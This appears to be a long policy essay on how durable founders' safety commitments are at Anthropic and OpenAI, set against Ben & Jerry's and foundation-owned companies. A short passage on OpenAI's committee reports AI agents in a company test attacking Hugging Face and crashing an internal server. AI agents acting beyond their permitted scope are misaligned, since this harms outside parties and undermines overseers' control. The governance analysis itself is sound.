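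Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he helped develop the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and pushed for the change for about a year. He thought the old rules pressured staff to find that models were safe, because if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop for years, with little benefit to the public. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable judgement, but he had felt the pressure himself.

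He believed the policy had worked best when its goals were ambitious but achievable. The level 3 rules got busy people across the company to cooperate on blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubted they would have done so otherwise. The higher levels were so far out of reach that they mostly left people confused about where to start.

Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The 2023 text only partly supports this. Its stated exception covered an imminent global catastrophe, not ordinary competition, and in the footnote Anthropic rejected other companies' risks as an excuse.

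### The case against it

Critics replied at length in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, often while defending the company against complaints that it had broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. This commenter accepted that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent.

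Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but to keep the rule that it would pause if those safeguards fell short. Karnofsky answered that he thought there was some truth in this, but had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically.

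Others objected that Anthropic treated the political climate as outside its control, when a leading developer could help change it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. One critic pointed to financial conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when the company listed its shares, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. These conflicts are a reason to look for support from people without a stake, though they don't make the two men's arguments wrong.

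Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping the promise, because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after examining the new reports and public goals. They saw three options for a company that could not meet its own standards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred that the company drop it openly.

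They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments. It could have guaranteed a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required board approval to release models above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on what rivals did. The collective action problem may explain why a company won't stop alone for years, but it is a poor reason to refuse to guarantee the size of a safety team.

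Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would make any leading company pause or slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's two pauses later in 2026 show that a company can stop much of its most advanced work for a week or two and remain competitive. But these pauses lasted days rather than years, and had more to do with security failures than with published thresholds.

### Good faith or competition

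These cases could show founders honestly revising their promises as facts change, or competition weakening promises no matter who is in charge. The two explanations are hard to separate because both companies openly cited competition. A founder who sincerely believes that pausing alone would do harm could publish nearly the same policy as one who just wants to keep selling.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and decided then that the risks they took did not excuse its own. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery either. Since then, the company had learned that its tests were inconclusive and that the highest level of security was out of reach. These are good reasons to redesign the thresholds, but weaker reasons to drop the general duty to pause, which was meant for situations in which safeguards were not ready.

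The timing also fits the competition explanation. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule this out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later the rewrite replaced that threshold with a much higher one. But a company also learns most about a rule's drawbacks when it is about to apply it, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change long before the model's release. Anthropic had also already published a report on the model's risk of sabotage.

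If the founders were only following the evidence, some revisions should have made the rules stricter at a real cost to the business. A few did, such as the thresholds Anthropic added in 2024 and 2025 for models that could speed up AI research or help state weapons programmes. The rewrite then turned much of what those thresholds would have required into advice for the industry. It also added duties, mainly to report and consult, which take staff time but do not stop a sale.

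Competition therefore probably mostly explains the direction in which Anthropic's commitments changed, while good faith may explain why the company announced the change early and argued for it in detail. Google's case also suggests competition, since Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies needed to stay ahead, not that AI weapons had become safer.

Anthropic's later conduct could settle more of this. If it gains a clear lead and then delays a profitable model, as its appendix requires, that would be strong evidence of good faith. If it instead finds a reason why the lead does not count, that would support the other reading. Outside reviewers could also test Karnofsky's claim about distorted judgements. If he is right, Anthropic's reports should now rate comparable models as more dangerous than its earlier assessments did, because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause.

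Lobbying is another test. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without regulators. Hassabis has since called for a US standards body for leading AI developers, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own argument implied it should. Supporting a general idea requires little sacrifice, so support for a specific bill that would delay the company's next model would be much more persuasive.

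### How a founder's standing can help a retreat

The founder who made a promise may also be the person best placed to withdraw it. When Karnofsky wrote that the old policy had design flaws, he was criticising his own idea, so it was harder to accuse him of not understanding its purpose. If a new chief executive from an advertising company had published the same text in 2029, many of the same readers would probably have taken it as proof that Anthropic had abandoned safety. Hassabis's signature on the 2025 post may have had a similar effect. Employees who wanted Google to honour the terms of DeepMind's sale could no longer assume that the man who had negotiated those terms would support them.

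The Stanford researchers who studied young technology firms thought that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made the original bargain break it, and the anger on LessWrong fits that. A founder's standing may make it easier to retreat from a commitment but still leave people less willing to believe the next promise.

At Anthropic the formal rules favoured the founders as well. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In February 2026 the directors chosen by the trust were still seven weeks away from holding a majority on the board. There is no public sign that the trustees objected, and they may have agreed. But if the policy had required the trustees' consent, the founders would have had to persuade people with no shares in the company before withdrawing the promise.

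## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the laws that outsiders can enforce

Anthropic's founders could rewrite their safety policy in 2026 because nobody outside the company had to agree. OpenAI's leaders had less freedom when they planned to end their nonprofit's control of the business, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could take them to court. The nonprofit kept its power to choose the company's directors and to stop a release. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left years earlier, sued over OpenAI's move towards profit and lost. Three states have passed laws that require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its framework.

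### How a nonprofit came to control the company

OpenAI's eleven co-founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. They worried about any one person or for-profit company controlling AI, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit and capped what its investors could earn.

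By 2025 only three of the eleven, Altman, Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba, were still at OpenAI. The nonprofit's control did not legally depend on any of them, because it belonged to the board, whoever its members were. That control also survived the board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023.

### What the attorneys general changed

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After news of the plan came out, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a new plan that left the nonprofit in control.

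Jennings credited the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. She had an interest in taking the credit, and OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and a petition from critics. Ten days after announcing the new plan, OpenAI (2025) still disputed the critics' case, writing to Bonta that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The attorneys general probably mattered most, though, because they had leverage the other critics lacked. The court refused Musk's request to step in if the two states did not approve the restructuring, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). Bonta could bring his own case. Only after OpenAI had made concessions did he tell Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan.

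OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation. At the time, the foundation held a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The foundation controls the company through Class N, a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also the power to remove them. It holds 26 percent of the ordinary shares and could easily lose a vote with those alone, but Class N would let it keep control of the board even if new share sales reduced that stake. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create any other stock that votes on directors.

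The foundation gave up the cap on investors' profits, and the mission no longer takes priority in every decision. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters they can weigh both. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

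### How firmly the conditions bind

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the state's conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. The memorandum has no expiry date and can end only if both sides agree in writing. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Attorney General Bonta entered into the agreement on behalf of the people of California, so it should remain in force after he and Altman leave their posts, although a future attorney general might enforce it less actively.

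Under the memorandum, OpenAI must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in the foundation's Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the foundation's expense, but would have to go to court to stop it.

The foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N stock. This would probably count as a change of control and trigger the notice, but the foundation's power still depends on its directors wanting to keep it. Most of these directors also sit on the company's board, so the people supervising the company are largely the people running it. OpenAI presents this overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance.

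A stock market listing would add investors who expect a return. In a July commentary, Fortune (2026) argued that US regulators should delay or set conditions on OpenAI's listing until the company had fully disclosed the risks in its governance. Class N could survive a listing, as Anthropic's Class T did. The memorandum would still require notice if OpenAI wanted to weaken it.

### The committee that can stop a release

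The foundation's most direct power over safety belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI therefore cannot remove this power by loosening its Preparedness Framework. California's memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

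The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman is arguably a counterexample. Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is better evidence against Weissman's claim. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback.

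This testimony is some of the best evidence that a safety commitment at OpenAI outlasted its early champions. The committee received its current authority in September 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, and evidently could delay a model without them. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or for how long. If it held back a minor model for two days, management would have had no reason to object.

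Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance with the conditions in September 2026. The table shows some of its ratings, which come from critics who wanted stronger terms and had little access to internal documents.

| Condition | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors | Compliant | It still held Class N stock |
| Committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
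| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents |
| Company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Potentially noncompliant | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Many had business ties to OpenAI or its industry |
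| A second director serves only on the foundation's board | To be determined | OpenAI had not named one, but had until late October |

The Hugging Face attack raised doubts about whether the committee learns of problems in time to act. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's tests, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee before the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

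A committee of part-time directors cannot follow hundreds of experiments without staff who can read technical reports and notice what managers have left out. California's memorandum requires the company to provide the foundation with the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree over how much that is, the foundation's board decides. Of the memorandum's conditions, this one comes closest to guaranteeing resources for safety. The foundation does not seem to have used this right to build an oversight staff, although it has hired people to make grants.

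Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing oversight. Still, if the directors see the foundation mainly as a source of grants, they are unlikely to demand the staff that California's terms allow.

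The foundation can also fund safety work. By September 2026 its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its causes. One of its programmes, led by Zaremba, deals with society's resilience to AI. Grants for such work could continue even if OpenAI cut its own safety teams, but outside researchers may not have the access to unreleased models that those teams have.

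The oversight staff would also need to know what the committee may decide. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security". If the company moved a hundred alignment researchers to product work, its directors could treat this as a safety decision and consider only the mission. They could also call it ordinary staffing and weigh the extra revenue, and the committee might then have no right to object. The definition matters more for safety budgets than for releases, which clearly fall within the committee's authority.

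Paul Christiano joined the committee and the foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, which satisfies Delaware's requirement for a second foundation director who is not also a company director. California's terms referred to a "current" foundation director, so a strict reader could object that Christiano was not yet on the board when OpenAI signed them, but his appointment seems to serve the condition's purpose.

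Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, OpenAI could strengthen the case for its committee by publishing when it delayed a model and why.

### Musk's lawsuit

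Musk sued in 2024, six years after leaving OpenAI's board. He had given the nonprofit $38 million, and he accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its founding mission and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the foundation.

Musk was also a competitor, having launched his own AI company, xAI, a year and a half before suing. OpenAI's lawyers described the case as an attempt to sabotage a rival. They said that he had supported creating a for-profit subsidiary and had attached no conditions to his donations. Musk's stake in xAI made him a less convincing defender of the public's interests than someone with nothing to gain, though it does not make his claims false.

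On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the limit was three years. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Because the claims were late, the jury also did not have to consider whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

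Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. It is unclear whether he did, and the court does not seem to have ruled on any appeal by early December.

Time limits make it especially hard to enforce a founding purpose, because organisations often drift from it gradually. Someone who sues after the first small change may have too little evidence to win. If they wait until the change is obvious, the organisation can argue that they should have sued years earlier. A departed founder also sees fewer internal documents and may learn of a change late. California gives its attorney general up to ten years to bring such a case, so the state can wait for a clearer pattern.

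### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

Even a timely lawsuit needs a plaintiff with standing, the legal right to bring that particular case. A charity's intended beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue for themselves, and the law generally gives the job to the state. OpenAI is an extreme example because its stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents them under state law, and California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in California.

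A charity's own directors can usually sue to protect its purpose too, but donors have a weaker position once they have given their money. Musk argued that a statute supported his case because OpenAI had solicited his donations and then misused them, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI replied that his gifts were unconditional, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. The verdict concerned only the deadline, so it did not settle this argument.

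Former staff had even less power. In 2025, twelve of them asked the court to hear their view that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots, but they did so in support of Musk's case and didn't bring their own. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case.

These restrictions protect charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes a decision. But they mean that a departed safety leader who sees OpenAI neglecting its mission will usually have to persuade an attorney general to act. An attorney general has many other duties and may want to keep a large employer in the state. Bonta's memorandum mentions OpenAI's thousands of jobs in California and its plans to hire more there.

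A founder who expects to leave could attach written conditions to donations, or give an independent organisation the right to sue if the company breaks a specific promise. The promise would still have to be precise enough for a judge to recognise a breach. A promise to "benefit all of humanity" would be much harder to enforce than a promise to employ at least 50 researchers on a named problem.

### Turning a voluntary framework into a duty

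State AI laws apply whether or not a company has a charitable purpose or a loyal founder. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These developers train the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, protects its models from theft and makes sure staff follow the rules.

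Before this law, a company that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's attorney general can now seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. No one else can, so the public again depends on one office. Companies must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers who might provide evidence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A shorter deadline helps only if the company knows about the incident, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

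Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could detect a commitment that a company has kept in name only. For example, a company might promise expert tests before each release, but its testing team might have lost so many people that it completes only half of them. An auditor with access to the test records should notice this more easily than outsiders would.

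The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Repeated violations could cost more, and a court case might reveal embarrassing internal documents, but a company rushing to release a profitable model could easily treat one fine as a business expense.

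Critics have already claimed that OpenAI violated California's AI safety laws by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to Not For Private Gain. As of early December 2026, the state did not seem to have announced a penalty or lawsuit over the release. The attorney general may have found no violation, may still be investigating or may never have taken up the complaint.

### What the laws leave to the company

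Once a framework has legal force, the company writing it has a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain called it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework calls for outside evaluations, for example, while the newer document provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The newer document also omits the rule about stopping development when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

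OpenAI did not openly withdraw the stronger promises, and a company might draft a legal document narrowly just to avoid being fined over a technicality. But if the attorney general can enforce only the narrower document, the rules most likely to delay an expensive model will still depend on executives choosing to follow them.

A company can also rewrite the framework that the law makes it follow. Under SB 53, it must review the framework at least once a year and publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The public can then see the change, but the company doesn't need anyone's consent to make it. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this.

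SB 53 sets no minimum for safety staff, safety budget or the share of compute used for safety. New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same general approach, and neither The Paypers nor Morrison Foerster mentions such a minimum in them. A company could therefore halve its alignment team without breaking any of the three laws, as long as it still did everything its framework required. It could make a particular level of resources enforceable by committing to that level in its framework, but it would then risk fines that a competitor with a vaguer framework would not.

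## Ben &amp; Jerry's and foundation-owned companies as longer tests

Most of the AI commitments are less than ten years old, so older companies can better show how founders' commitments hold up over time. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract protected the founders' social mission. Those protections worked for about twenty years and then failed. Carl Zeiss, the German optics company, has belonged to a foundation since the 1890s. That foundation holds the votes itself, whereas Ben & Jerry's relied on promises from an owner that controlled the votes.

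### What the founders sold and what they kept

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, valued the company at $326 million when it announced the purchase (Unilever, 2000). Cohen later gave the merger agreement to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022).

The agreement set up a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors who nominated their own successors each year, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the seven asked it to in writing. It appointed only one director itself, in addition to the chief executive.

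The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the name if a majority reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand's essential character.

Unilever kept most of an owner's ordinary powers. It appointed, paid and could dismiss the chief executive, after consulting a committee that at first consisted of Cohen and Greenfield. If Unilever and the board could not agree on the yearly business plan, Unilever decided. The table also shows who the agreement said could enforce each promise, besides the companies that signed it.

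| Subject | Who decided | Outsiders who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | The directors nominated their own successors | The directors and their nominees |
| Social mission and brand | Mainly the board | Nobody |
| Yearly charitable payments | The company paid and the board divided the money | Nobody |
| Chief executive | Unilever, after consultation | Nobody |
| Business plan and budget | Unilever, if talks failed | Nobody |
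| Early job protection, a living wage and a venture fund | Unilever accepted minimum terms | Two named people, with their legal costs paid |

The yearly payments were to be $1.1 million for at least ten years, about 8 percent of the company's 1999 operating income. The sum rose with producer prices and the volume of ice cream sold, so it grew with the business, unlike the compute OpenAI promised in 2023. The board could give the money to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that funds activist groups. After ten years, the payments could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.

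Valley News reported that the foundation has no endowment and depends on this yearly money. An endowment of $27.5 million, about 8 percent of the sale price, would have produced the original $1.1 million a year at a 4 percent return. Its income would not have kept pace with sales, but no later executive could have stopped it.

### Two decades of use

The directors used their powers to prevent the closure of a factory in Vermont, resist cheaper ingredients and adopt standards that excluded genetically modified ones, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the foundation and the directors filed jointly. They are suing the owner and have reason to praise their own record. But Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026) also dates the breakdown to about two decades after the sale.

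The founders had little to do with this later success. Jochanan Senf, the current chief executive, told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, that Cohen has had no formal role for a long time. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board during its fights with Unilever, joined it only in 2008. Founder imprinting seems to have worked here through the right to choose successors. If anything, the later directors were more willing to annoy the owner than the founders had needed to be.

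In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, which would keep selling in the West Bank. The independent directors sued, but a judge refused to block the deal, Just Food reported that August.

The board and Unilever could both cite the contract. It gave the board a say over use of the name and Unilever control of operations and finance, and selling a business to a licensee involves all of these. The board's veto also covered only actions "by the CEO", and in this case Unilever, the owner, had acted. OpenAI's articles leave a similar gap by not defining "safety and security".

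The two sides settled in December 2022. Sales in Israel and the West Bank continued, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*, so the board lost the decision it cared about. In return, the directors say, Unilever made new promises to respect their authority, give $5 million to organisations that the chair would choose, and pay $20 million over time to a group that supports Palestinian farmers.

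Ben & Jerry's directors were back in court in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking several statements about the war in Gaza. They later accused it of also blocking a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Unilever denied censoring the company.

The people on Unilever's side had changed too. Peter ter Kulve took over its ice cream division in 2024. According to the directors' brief, he wrote to Mittal that nobody had briefed him on the farmers' agreement, and asked who the group was. If that is accurate, then within about two years of the settlement, the executive responsible for a large promise did not know about it. A contract can remain valid after its signatories leave, but their successors may not know what it says unless someone tells them.

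### How the owner got round the board

Unilever could replace the chief executive without changing the board. In March 2025 it told the directors that it planned to remove Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than thirty years. The brief alleges that Unilever gave the directors four days to respond and had criticised Stever in a performance review for giving in to them. Unilever said that he resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

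Even a patient consultation might not have saved Stever's job, because the contract gave the directors a right to discuss the choice of chief executive but not to make it. Senf, who had spent much of his career at Unilever, became chief executive that year. A board that controls a company's mission but can't choose its chief executive has to rely on that executive's goodwill to carry the mission out.

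Greenfield resigned in September 2025, writing that the independence the founders had based the sale on was gone. His resignation drew attention to the dispute but did not change anyone's powers, because he had no vote.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum changed the rules for Ben & Jerry's board. A new nine-year limit that counted years already served ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

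Magnum denies dismantling the board. It said the rules would preserve the brand's social mission, Just Food reported. A nine-year limit is common for independent directors in Europe, and Mittal had served for about 17 years. But the 2000 agreement set no such limit, and it barred the owner from removing independent directors unless their colleagues requested it. Making a director ineligible has the same effect as removal.

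On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of another. He wrote that the independent directors' powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments under the 2022 settlement.

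The agreement's list of who could enforce it explains much of this result. The foundation could enforce a single $5 million payment due at the time of the sale, but not the yearly payments. The list names nobody for the social mission, so only the companies that had signed could enforce that promise. Ben & Jerry's was the one that would want to, but after the sale it could sue Unilever only with Unilever's help, because Unilever owned it. The founders' side had anticipated this danger elsewhere, naming two people to defend the staff's jobs and requiring Unilever to pay their lawyers.

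Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and indicated that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes them as experienced in areas such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement called for.

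Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Magnum accused her in September of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has ruled on either side's account. Magnum's accusations, even if true, would be a reason to replace one director, but six departed.

The foundation has lost its funding and its office. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026) said it would suspend operations on 31 December unless it won in court. The commitment to fund it has lapsed in practice, though Magnum disputes the foundation's account. The independent board survives in name, and the new directors could restore some of its independence if they oppose the owner on something expensive.

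Parts of the mission continue under Senf, who told Brady about fair trade sourcing, support for refugees in Britain and a campaign against hate in Europe, all causes that Magnum also accepts. Brady reported that sales had grown about 9 percent for the year to date, so the fight has not obviously hurt the business, and Magnum has little commercial reason to give the old directors their powers back.

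### Owners that are foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling share of a business and has no owners or members. Its charter usually requires the board to look after the company and spend part of the dividends on charity. In many foundations, the board elects its own successors. The founder gives up the shares permanently, so the founder's heirs cannot sell them.

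The physicist Ernst Abbe, Carl Zeiss's business partner, set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889, a year after Zeiss died, and soon transferred his shares to it. Its 1896 statute limited working hours, gave workers paid holidays and pensions, and directed money to science. Abbe died in 1905, but the foundation still owns all of Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute forbids it to sell them.

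Germany's division after the Second World War split the company in two, and a reform in 2004 turned the foundation's businesses into separate stock corporations. The foundation therefore kept its control by accepting large changes in how it exercised it.

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is listed on the stock market but controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of the shares but about 77 percent of the votes, because its class of shares carries ten times as many votes per share as the listed class. In autumn 2025 the foundation and the company's board disagreed about how extensively to change the board's membership. The chair and six other directors left, and in November shareholders elected the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, to lead the board.

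Independent directors at Ben & Jerry's lost their seats after disagreeing with the company's owner, and directors at Novo Nordisk left after disagreeing with the foundation that owned it. The foundation's complaint was commercial, since the company had been losing ground in the market for obesity drugs. The episode shows that a foundation can use its votes to replace a board within weeks, but it isn't evidence that the foundation would do the same to defend a purpose that reduced profits.

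### What the Danish studies found

Denmark is the best place to study industrial foundations because it has more than a thousand, most of them small. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied them for about thirty years. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, used Danish company records to compare foundation-owned firms with others. The foundation-owned firms changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this group's research, foundation-owned companies have about a 60 percent chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent for other companies.

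That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, because founders can only give away companies that still exist, and usually do so after decades of success. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 companies start in the same year, and 110 are alive after 30 years, 100 after 40 and 66 after 70. A new company then has a 10 percent chance of lasting 40 years, while one that has already lasted 30 has a 60 percent chance of lasting another 40. If founders typically handed over their companies after 30 years, this example would show the whole gap even if foundations made no difference.

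Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily account for the founder's judgement that the company was worth preserving. A study of foundations that exist today also misses those that sold their companies or failed along with them.

Slower turnover of managers may mean that foundations are patient, or that they tolerate poor managers because no shareholder can force a change. Longer tenures would mean a safety commitment faces fewer risky handovers, but they would also keep a chief executive who is indifferent to it in place for longer.

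Economists had expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, since nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well. Thomsen and Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that those listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other listed companies. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen studied data on more than a hundred Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies performed better where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management, for instance by having fewer members in common.

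This correlation may exist because well-run companies are more likely to keep the two boards apart. Still, it gives little support to OpenAI's case for having mostly the same people on both of its boards.

All these studies measured the health of companies. None tested whether a foundation kept to its founder's wishes when doing so was expensive, the question that matters most for safety. An AI company could stay profitable for 40 years under a foundation's ownership while its safety teams disappeared.

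### What carries over to AI companies

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 is the closest match to Ben & Jerry's, because in both cases the founders sold to a much larger company and asked for a board to protect their purpose. Ben & Jerry's negotiated far more detailed terms than DeepMind is known to have obtained, and made enough of its disputes public for outsiders to see where those terms failed. Its owner still prevailed. Founders who sell voting control should probably expect a protective board to last only as long as the owner tolerates it.

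Like the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose their own successors. Ben & Jerry's shows that this can keep a body committed to its purpose long after the founders step back. But the trust also owns the share that elects Anthropic's directors, so it does not need an owner to elect them. As a stockholder, it would probably have a better position in court than Mittal and her colleagues did. The remaining danger is a change to the rules on who may serve. Magnum used such a change to empty a board it had no right to dismiss. The trust agreement is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check who could change those rules.

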